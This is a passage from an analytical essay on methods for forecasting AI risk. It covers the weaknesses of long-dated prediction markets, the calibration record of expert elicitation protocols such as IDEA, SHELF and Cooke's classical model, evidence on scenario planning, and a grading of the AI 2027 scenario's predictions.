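The price could be much further from the true chance and still go uncorrected. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2050 is worth 39 cents today, so No is worth 38 cents to this trader and Yes is worth 0.8 cents. At any Yes price between 0.8 and 62 cents, a trader who knows the true chance and holds the contract to the end would do better with the bond than with either side of the bet. Selling early could bring a quicker profit, but only if other traders move the price in the right direction first, and they have the same incentives.

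Markets on extinction have another problem, because nobody would be alive to collect on Yes. Suppose the true chance is 20% and Yes costs 10 cents. Yes is underpriced, but the buyer would be dead whenever it paid. No pays in every future in which anyone is left to collect. To a trader who cares only about money, Yes is therefore worth nothing, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. The interest problem can keep the price too high, and this one removes the financial reason to buy when it is too low, so the price is not a reliable guide to the risk of extinction.

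Yes is also a bad bet on a disaster that some people would survive if it would destroy the exchange or make dollars worthless, because winners would have no usable payout.

### Few traders, motivated traders and unclear outcomes

Distant contracts also attract little trading. In Dana and colleagues' data, market prices were less accurate relative to pooled beliefs when settlement was months away and when the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wide. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days, had low volume and poor accuracy.

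Prices in a thin market are cheap to manipulate. If an automated market maker used the Good Judgment Project's settings but paid $1 a contract, moving the price from 10% to 20% would cost about $29. A company or campaign group that wanted a headline about AI risk could easily afford that. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade in one exchange's market on the 2012 US presidential election and warn in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that rich partisans could manipulate such markets.

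The usual answer to concerns about manipulation is that other traders can profit by correcting the price. Dana and colleagues cite laboratory markets in which attempts to mislead usually failed, and sometimes made prices more accurate, because others had an incentive to trade on what they believed. This argument is convincing for an election next week, but correcting the price of a contract on 2050 might earn 0.35% a year, so a manipulated price could last a long time.

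Someone must also decide whether the event happened. In Le's data, 98.6% of Kalshi markets past their closing date had a definite yes or no, but only 94.1% of political ones did. "Loss of control to AI" would be harder to settle than most political questions. Suppose the true chance of the event is 2%, and there is an 8% chance that the judge will rule Yes even if it doesn't happen. The probability that the contract pays is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 9.8%. A price of 10 cents for a $1 contract would be about right, but anyone who read it as the chance of the event would overestimate that chance about fivefold.

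### Possible repairs

Paying interest on traders' stakes deals with the most obvious obstacle. If the exchange pays what a bond would, buying No at 90 cents earns that interest plus about 0.35% a year. But the trader also has to trust the exchange for 24 years. If there were a 1% chance each year that it would fail and take the money, the chance of losing everything by 2050 would be 21%, which far outweighs an 8.9% gain. Interest should help a good deal with contracts lasting two or three years, where the extra return is larger and the exchange is more likely to survive, but a trader who bet on extinction still couldn't collect.

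Conditional markets cancel all bets and refund the money if a stated condition isn't met. A pair of them could estimate how likely a billion-dollar AI accident is if a company releases a model with outside testing and without it. The difference between the two estimates can be a badly wrong measure of the effect of testing, because companies may test dangerous models more often than mild ones. Suppose testing halves the risk of every model, from 2% to 1% for mild models and from 20% to 10% for dangerous ones. Suppose also that companies mostly skip testing for mild models, so 90% of untested models are mild but only 30% of tested ones are. Perfectly accurate markets would then put the risk at 3.8% for untested models and 7.3% for tested ones. A minister who took that difference as the effect of testing would wrongly conclude that testing raises the risk and should be abolished.

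Choosing at random which models to test would solve that problem, where feasible. Dividing the price of "condition and accident" by the price of "condition" would overestimate the conditional probability if AI contracts had the same markup that Moshrefi found on sports parlays. A conditional market on an accident decades away also has the same interest problem as any other market that long.

Short-run proxy questions look more promising, because people can trade on them, get paid and build a track record within a year or two. Their weakness is the link to the distant event. Suppose a serious AI accident by 2029 has a 60% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance otherwise, and the chance of catastrophe starts at 2%. That estimate should rise to 5.8% if the accident happens and fall to 1.0% if it doesn't. A market can price the accident well, but the 60%, the 20% and the 2%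 still come from someone's judgment. *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* describes such indicators as expected, but not known, to be informative about the long term.

Polls can also use reciprocal scoring, proposed by Karger and colleagues, which rewards people for predicting another skilled group's answer, so there is no need to wait for questions to resolve. The same forum post describes a test on questions that did resolve, in which forecasters scored this way were statistically as accurate as those scored against events. In a second study, on the effects of COVID-19 policies, only 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. Some of the others had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even when they thought it might be wrong, a form of herding that this scoring rewards.

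## The calibration record of expert elicitation workshops

An expert elicitation workshop can work with a handful of specialists and a day or two, whereas tournaments and markets need many questions and forecasters. Organisers mostly ask experts for ranges, so the basic check on calibration is the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value.

The best-known procedures are the IDEA protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and Roger Cooke's classical model. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) count more than a hundred commissioned applications of the three, but know of no experiment large enough to compare them. The evidence for each comes mostly from separate studies of that procedure.

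### The IDEA protocol

An IDEA organiser asks each expert for the lowest plausible value of a quantity, then the highest, then a best estimate, and then how confident they are that the range contains the true value. Asking for the bounds first keeps people from anchoring on their best estimate. People who choose their own confidence level also tend to be less overconfident than people asked for a range at a fixed level, such as 90%.

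The organiser then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 100, and she is 60% confident that the answer lies between 70 and 160. To get an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80/60, which gives 60 to 180. The rule is crude, but the expert can change the result if it doesn't match what she believes.

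Next, the experts see all the ranges on one chart, without names, and discuss why the ranges differ. They check whether they read the question differently and look for reasons they might be wrong, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser usually averages these with equal weights.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this by email with 76 people in eight groups. The participants predicted measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then noticed a mistake during the discussion and changed the estimate to 0.6, much closer to the measured value of 0.14.

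Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups improved less. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, a gain of only one question in 13. When a group's best estimate changed, it became more accurate just 52% of the time.

The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from participants reconsidering their answers. In Gürçay and colleagues' experiment, students who answered twice on their own did not improve significantly, which is some reason to think the discussion helped.

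Researchers also used IDEA in the IARPA forecasting tournament. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, analysed forecasts by 150 participants and found that most of those who changed their forecasts moved closer to the actual outcome. They also became more confident, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who commented more and shared more sources had better Brier scores, though diligent people may both participate more and forecast better. This study had no control group either. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the protocol performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market.

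In the repliCATS project, groups used a version of IDEA to predict which published social science findings would replicate. Fraser and colleagues reported in 2023 that the groups classified 84% correctly in a validation study. That study used only 25 findings, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

### SHELF

SHELF starts in much the same way. Experts review the same evidence and privately write down their own distributions, for example by giving a median and quartiles. A facilitator plots the curves and leads a discussion. The group then has to agree on a single distribution.

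The facilitator asks the group to decide what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. Suppose two experts expect between 10 and 20 incidents and a third expects between 40 and 80. An observer who can't tell who is right would want a distribution that covers both ranges. All three experts can accept that distribution without giving up their own views. The facilitator then points out what the agreed distribution implies, such as a 5% chance of more than 70 incidents, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong.

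The drawback is that SHELF doesn't collect a second set of private estimates, so nobody can check afterwards whether individuals learned something or gave in to the group. There is also little evidence on its accuracy. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports what Hanea and colleagues believe was the first test of it. The group's distribution was better than the experts' initial ones, but the test included only three experts.

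### The classical model, with a worked example

Cooke's classical model tests experts instead of asking them to agree. Experts answer the questions of interest and perhaps ten to fifteen test questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and one with a 5% chance of being too low.

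If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The organiser compares the actual shares, s, with these ideal shares, p, over N questions:

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bins

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as the expert's, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so narrow ranges help only if they contain the truth about as often as they should.

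In an invented example, three experts answer ten test questions. For one of them, Ines, T is 20 × (2 × 0.1 ln 2 + 2 × 0.4 ln 0.889) = 0.89, which gives a calibration score of 0.83.

| | Ines | Mara | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below range, lower part, upper part, above | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
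| Product | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Weight | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Weight with a cut-off at 0.05 | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Karl sounds the most precise, but half of the true values fall outside his ranges. The usual software tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled answer the best score on the test questions. Here a cut-off of 0.05 removes Karl.

Suppose the real question is how many hospitals a new kind of malware will hit next year. Ines's distribution gives a 20% chance of more than 100, Mara's 10% and Karl's 1%. Equal weights give a combined chance of 10%, and performance weights with the cut-off give 15%.

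These weights can depend heavily on luck. If one of the three values below Karl's ranges had landed in the upper part of his range instead, his calibration score would be 0.10, his weight would rise from zero to 20%, and the pooled answer would fall to 12%. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, reports the same sensitivity in the reef data, where one more miss in 13 questions lowered the calibration score from the highest possible, 0.93, to the best anyone achieved, 0.53.

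### Do the weights work on new questions?

In an early collection of 45 studies, the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, beat equal weighting in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result. The comparison used the model's own scoring formula, and it used the same questions that had set the weights. Experts who did badly on those questions got low weights, so the pooled answer does better on them than it would with equal weights.

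A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the result on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 professional studies with 4 to 21 experts each. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about once in a thousand times. The combined score for performance weights was 1.44 times that of equal weights on the remaining questions, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights.

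The 1.44 is roughly the product of two ratios. On new questions, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights but only about 75% of the calibration score, so the gain came from narrower distributions. That trade-off may suit a company deciding how much stock to hold, but it is worse for a government worried about catastrophe, because the weighting trims the tails, where the outcomes it fears most are.

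The effect of weighting also varied widely between studies, from cutting the combined score by more than half to multiplying it by 7.5. Neither the number of experts nor the number of test questions predicted the effect. Weighting worked better when the panel's best expert was well calibrated, which makes sense, since it can't favor a good expert if the panel has none. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) suggests that the weaker members matter too. It applied the method to panels of language models and found that simple averaging was competitive when every member was strong, while the advantage of weighting became clearer once unreliable members were added.

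Critics have found smaller gains from performance weighting. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, used the others to set the experts' weights, and predicted the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

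Colson and Cooke answer that leaving out one question biases the test against the weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, so the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%, even though the toss to be predicted is a tail. If a head is left out instead, the pooled chance of heads falls to 32%. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much of the critics' result it explains.

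Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised another objection in 2015, that stable differences in skill between experts are too hard to measure. The tournament evidence counts against the strongest version of this objection, since forecasters' ranks persisted from one season to the next, but those forecasters answered far more than ten questions.

Much of the benefit may be available without weighting experts by performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed answers from 530 experts to 580 test questions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved point forecasts by 46% compared with averaging their medians. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. An organiser with no time to write test questions can still get the first gain by asking experts for ranges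 and combining the resulting distributions with equal weights.

### Narrow ranges and how averaging can hide them

Most experts give ranges that are too narrow or badly placed. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies passed the calibration test at the 5% level, which 95% of perfectly calibrated experts should pass. On the reef questions, 23 of 58 passed.

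Pooling can correct this or make it worse, depending on the method. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100. Averaging the lower bounds and then the upper bounds gives 45 to 55, which neither expert believes. Averaging their probability distributions puts about half the probability at each end, so the pooled range runs from near 0 to near 100. The wide range is less appealing in a report, but it shows that the experts disagree.

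IDEA organisers commonly average the bounds because it is simple. Averaging the distributions instead requires only a different calculation, and it failed the calibration test once in the 33 studies, compared with 18 times for averaging the bounds. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found that 90% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time when made by averaging bounds and 85% of the time when made by averaging distributions.

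Averaging experts' best estimates can work poorly when a few of them are wildly wrong. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that the errors in experts' point forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Cooke's simulations show that the average of such forecasts may not stabilise as more experts join, because a single extreme estimate can outweigh dozens of sensible ones and each new expert may add another.

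### Who runs the workshop and who joins it

A facilitator can influence the result by choosing whom to call on, which disagreement to pursue and when to stop. The risk is greatest in SHELF, where the facilitator steers the group towards one curve, and smallest in the classical model, where experts don't discuss their answers. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measures this influence in structured elicitation. Running the same questions with two similar groups and two facilitators would at least show whether the answers depend on the facilitator. Hiding names on the charts, as *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends for medical workshops, limits the influence of seniority but not of the facilitator.

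Organisers often choose panellists by reputation or by asking experts to recommend each other. Neither method identified the best forecasters on the reef. Years of experience and self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy, and the most accurate people were not among those their peers had recommended. Peers recommended more than twice as many men as women, although the men's 80% ranges contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's. The sample is too small to say much about men and women in general, but it suggests that people who sound like experts do not necessarily know the limits of their knowledge.

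Recommendations can also produce a panel that agrees from the start. If one well-known researcher names five people, and each of them names colleagues, the panel may consist of a single school of thought. The members' ranges will overlap and their discussion will be short. Test questions can expose this problem only if the school's shared assumptions affect the answers to those questions, not just the forecast of the distant event.

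Experts may agree more after a workshop because they learned something or because they copied each other. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts estimated how well African species cope with different land uses. After discussion, uncertainty about the average score fell for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores.

Larger panels don't do much better than small ones. In the reef study, the average of all 58 people who finished was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine. About a quarter of the participants dropped out between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people.

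### What could serve as a test question for AI risk?

Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about what makes a good test question. They advise using test questions that have the same format as the real question and require the same kind of thinking, because there is no reason to assume that skill at one type of task transfers to another. A panel on AI risk that has to estimate the probability of a single catastrophe should therefore not rely only on its record of giving 90% ranges for benchmark scores.

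Knowledge about AI dates quickly, which rules out many obvious questions. If the organiser asks how well last year's models did on a test, the answer depends on who remembers the result, and companies may already have replaced those models. Questions about the future can't be scored until the results arrive. The reef participants first answered in March 2016, and the last results arrived in October. Over seven months, an AI panel's views about current models could become out of date before anyone had scored them.

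Unpublished results avoid both problems. A testing organisation could finish an evaluation, keep the results secret for a week, and ask the panel to predict them. Several other kinds of question could help:

| Test question | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a finished but unpublished evaluation | Scores arrive within days, and nobody can look up the answer | Staff at the company may already know it |
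| How much an AI model helps novices in a controlled trial | It concerns a step between capability and harm | Trials are slow and expensive |
| The number of reported AI incidents next quarter | It concerns real harm | Reporting rules may change |
| A little-known figure from the past year | The organiser can score it immediately | It may reward memory over judgment |

Changes in reporting can make forecasting questions unusable. The reef study lost its question about stranded turtles because the agency changed how it collected the data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and says that such risk models are hard to validate because data on harm from AI are scarce.

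Writing the test questions also reduces the number of experts available for the panel. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a workshop on an oyster parasite for which two specialists helped write 15 test questions and therefore could not join the panel. Losing two people could matter in an AI specialty where only a few dozen people know the subject well.

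The answers to AI test questions are also likely to be correlated. If a company unexpectedly releases a much stronger model, the answers to ten benchmark questions may all fall above an expert's ranges, and that single surprise would make a well-calibrated expert look badly calibrated.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measured this effect. In simulations with related questions, the standard calibration test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

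Calleo proposes corrections to the score, but their results depend on assumptions about how the questions are related. An organiser can reduce the problem from the start by mixing questions about model capabilities, attackers' behaviour, company spending and government decisions, as long as the panel needs to know about all four to answer its real question.

The evidence that skill carries over from one set of questions to another is strongest when the two sets are similar and close in time. Colson and Cooke's held-out questions came from the same studies, experts and sitting as the questions that set the weights. In the IARPA tournament, Hanea and colleagues grouped each year's best performers together, and the group did better than the others the following year, but not by a statistically significant margin. Neither result shows that someone who predicts next month's AI evaluation results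 well can also judge the chance of losing control of AI in 2045. Direct tests of this kind of long-range judgment are rare in any field, because workshops usually concern quantities that nobody expects to observe soon.

Test questions are still worth asking. If a panel's 90% ranges contain only half of the answers, that is a good reason to distrust its other ranges. Test questions can also show whether performance weights would have helped the panel, if the organiser holds some questions back from the weighting. If the weighted and equal-weighted answers to the real question differ widely, the panel should publish both, since ten or fifteen test questions are rarely enough to tell which is better.

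## Scenario planning and what studies of its effects show

Participants in a scenario workshop imagine several futures and check whether a plan would work in each, rather than estimating quantities as experts do in an elicitation workshop. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used the method, a figure that Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) cite in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They searched for experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgment and found three, all with students.

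### From driving forces to indicators

The usual procedure starts with a decision. Suppose a government can pay for some of three projects: inspectors for large AI data centres, an emergency team for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and a retraining fund for workers. Its planners first list the driving forces, meaning outside developments that could change which projects are worthwhile, such as the price of computing, export controls and public opinion. They then pick two that are both important and hard to predict. Here they might choose how quickly AI takes over AI research, and whether the strongest models stay inside a few companies. Two possibilities for each give four scenarios:

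| | A few companies control the strongest models | Anyone can download the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up gradually | Supervised giants | Crowded market |
| AI research speeds up suddenly | Closed race | Open scramble |

The group writes each scenario as a detailed story and judges how useful each project would be in it. Inspectors are useful in the left-hand column but can do little once copies run on thousands of private machines. The emergency team is a robust choice because it is useful in all four scenarios. Finally, the planners choose indicators, which are early signs of which future is arriving, such as how many months the best downloadable model lags behind the best closed one. If that gap shrinks for a year, the government might postpone hiring inspectors.

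Using only two uncertainties keeps the exercise manageable but leaves a lot out. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 candidate parameters for its scenarios of advanced AI and used feedback from outside experts to refine the scenarios. Even with two settings each, 25 parameters allow more than 33 million combinations. A group has to choose a handful, and if it overlooks an important force, that force will be missing from every scenario.

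### Preparing for a future and estimating its odds

Scenarios can widen the range of futures that planners consider or help people estimate how likely those futures are. Most scenario planners want to widen the range. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, describes scenario planning as using plausibility instead of probability and focusing on potential extreme outcomes.

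A scenario only has to be plausible to show a gap in a plan, but deciding how much to spend on closing the gap requires estimating how likely the scenario is. If an emergency team costs $10 million and would save $200 million in the open scramble but nothing otherwise, it pays for itself only if that scenario has more than a 5% chance.

Shell's experience in the 1970s is the standard success story, but it is weak evidence of how often scenario planning works. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), one of Shell's early scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Managers ignored it, partly because a small group of central planners had written the scenarios without enough top leaders. Later scenarios had more influence, though they were perhaps less farsighted. In any case, when planners deliberately write several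 very different scenarios, there is a good chance that one will resemble what happens.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 33% chance. Readers tend to feel that added details make a story more likely, because each one helps them picture how the ending could come about. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more likely than one of the events in it.

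Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one.

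Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a related explanation for why breaking an event into branches makes it seem more likely. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description H brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence, s(H), which people weigh against the support for the alternative, A:

judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

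A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" therefore seems more likely than "death from natural causes", though both describe the same event.

The invented numbers below illustrate how this can affect an AI risk workshop. The question is whether AI will cause a week-long national blackout by 2035. The example assumes that the three listed causes are the only possible ones and that no two can occur together.

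| What the panel judges | Support | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a blackout | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Criminals with AI, a state with AI or a faulty AI controller causes a blackout | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Criminals with AI cause it | 1.5 | 8.5 | 15% |
| A state with AI causes it | 1.5 | 8.5 | 15% |
| A faulty AI controller causes it | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The three separate branches add up to 40%, twice the 20% the panel gave the event as a whole. The panel would put the chance of no blackout at 80%, which brings the total to 120%. A yes-or-no question would not have revealed the problem, because Tversky and Koehler found that judgments of two complementary outcomes add up to 100%.

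People may raise their estimates because they take a researcher's list as a hint that the items on it are important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples who have as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. Nobody could take a random digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

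Dividing each figure by the total makes the panel's estimates add up to 100% again, with a 33% chance of a blackout and a 67% chance of none. But 33% is not necessarily closer to the truth than the original 20%. The list corrected an oversight if the panel had forgotten about faulty controllers, but only made them more vivid if the panel had already taken them into account.

Planners can at least describe good outcomes as carefully as bad ones. Suppose the panel also hears how operators might isolate the grid, police might catch the criminals, and engineers might find the fault in testing. If that raises the support for "no blackout" from 8 to 12, the 33% estimate falls to 25%. A workshop that writes five disaster stories and one line about everything going well is likely to raise its participants' estimates of the risk.

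### Tetlock's experts and their branches

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same inflation among experts on real political questions. In the main study in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), as Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, so their probabilities had to add up to one. In separate scenario exercises, Tetlock had experts imagine how different futures could come about. The more branches they imagined, the more likely those branches seemed, until the probabilities added up to more than one.

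The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, and weaker among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes had an advantage elsewhere in the study. Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But the same openness seems to have made foxes take too many stories seriously at once. An organiser who recruits open-minded people for an AI panel should therefore be especially careful about asking for probabilities straight after a scenario session.

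Intelligence analysts are also susceptible to unpacking effects. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that a technique in which analysts compare evidence against competing hypotheses did not improve accuracy. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging across analysts cut the mean error by 61%. Averaging reduces error by itself, so the adjustment accounts for only part of that reduction, but it takes almost no effort and a scenario workshop could easily do the same.

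### What scenarios do to confidence

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, suggested that people's tendency to overrate stories could partly offset their usual overconfidence in their forecasts. A vivid story about an outcome they had dismissed may make it seem more likely than it is, which can lead them to widen a forecast range that was too narrow.

His MBA students did give wider ranges after using scenarios, for quantities such as their company's profit margin or market share, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the experiment had no control group. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek ran an experiment with a control group, asking psychology undergraduates for 50-year forecasts of figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than the control group. The results may differ because the business students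 knew more about their subject, or because their experiment had no control group.

Neither change is evidence of better calibration. A wider range is an improvement if the old one missed the truth too often, as experts' ranges commonly do, but a range can also be too wide. No one can check the 50-year forecasts until the 2040s.

In the third student experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way. A manager with this bias might approve a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "loses 400 of 600", so reducing it makes decisions more consistent. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but people who have spent hours on an exercise have some reason to think it helped.

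### Road planners and port planners

Phadnis and colleagues studied the kind of people who make such decisions, in one-day workshops at three American transport agencies. Company executives and public planners assessed proposed roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert said privately whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to a group that discussed one scenario in the morning. After lunch, everyone heard about all the scenarios.

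At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgments changed by the end of the day, but average confidence only rose from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, 55% of judgments changed, again with no significant overall shift in confidence.

The morning session changed what experts recommended. At the port, 63% of experts' changes of mind about investments that suited their scenario were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% across all changed judgments. For investments that their scenario made wasteful, 69% of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% across all changed judgments. Experts who were certain beforehand changed only about 37% of their judgments.

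The experts' preference for investments that suited their scenario may not reflect learning. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so getting one was no evidence that its future was more likely than the others. A planner who recommends a railway because they happened to read the scenario in which railways do well has been influenced by chance. The experts may also have found good reasons in the discussion that apply in other futures. The pattern is partly circular, because the same experts' votes determined which investments counted as suiting a scenario. Still, an organiser should let everyone see all the scenarios before asking for a recommendation.

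At the third agency, 27 experts chose among investment strategies before and after seeing several scenarios. Support for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. This is the best evidence here that scenarios can widen planning. But the workshops had no control groups, and because each expert made 13 choices, the 351 pairs of answers amount to far fewer than 351 independent observations. Flexibility is also not always better, because keeping money uncommitted is wasteful when a need is already clear, such as a bridge that must be replaced now. It is valuable if planners will learn which future is coming early enough to act.

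None of these experiments compared forecasts with outcomes. A 2001 field study cited by Phadnis and colleagues found that companies that use scenarios grow faster and earn more, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning. The closest thing to a test of accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose scenario course improved forecasts less than its probability course did.

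### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is an AI scenario with enough dates and numbers to check. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they wrote one path with two endings instead of four contrasting futures. They drafted the story in steps that each covered a few months, and when they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on trends, war games and experts' comments. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then develops superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost all mental work, during 2027.

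Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had seen no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. That is a reason to widen people's thinking, so the project had both aims.

The authors' own organisation published its first grades in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised this to between 70% and 90%. The individual results varied much more than the totals suggest:

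| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |
| China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
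| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The last comparison, from Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows that an unusually aggressive scenario underestimated the leading company's revenue by a wide margin. Todd also repeats the 70% to 90% figure, but that is the scenario authors' own grade, not an independent assessment.

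The grade depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the second method gave that subject nearly half the weight. For the August grade, the AI Futures Project dropped older predictions, including missed predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't by itself show that events sped up.

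A pace is still useful for revising a forecast. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, which moves the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the same pace applies to every step, including those nobody has seen yet.

In November, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, a closely related measure had been one of the furthest behind the scenario. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not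 be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own forecasting model had given such a large effect a chance of under 4%.

### Criticism of the model behind it

The most detailed criticism concerns the calculations published with the story. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected to the forecast of when AI would match the best human coders, and said that most of the objections still applied after an update. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerns a "superexponential" curve for the length of tasks AI can complete, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

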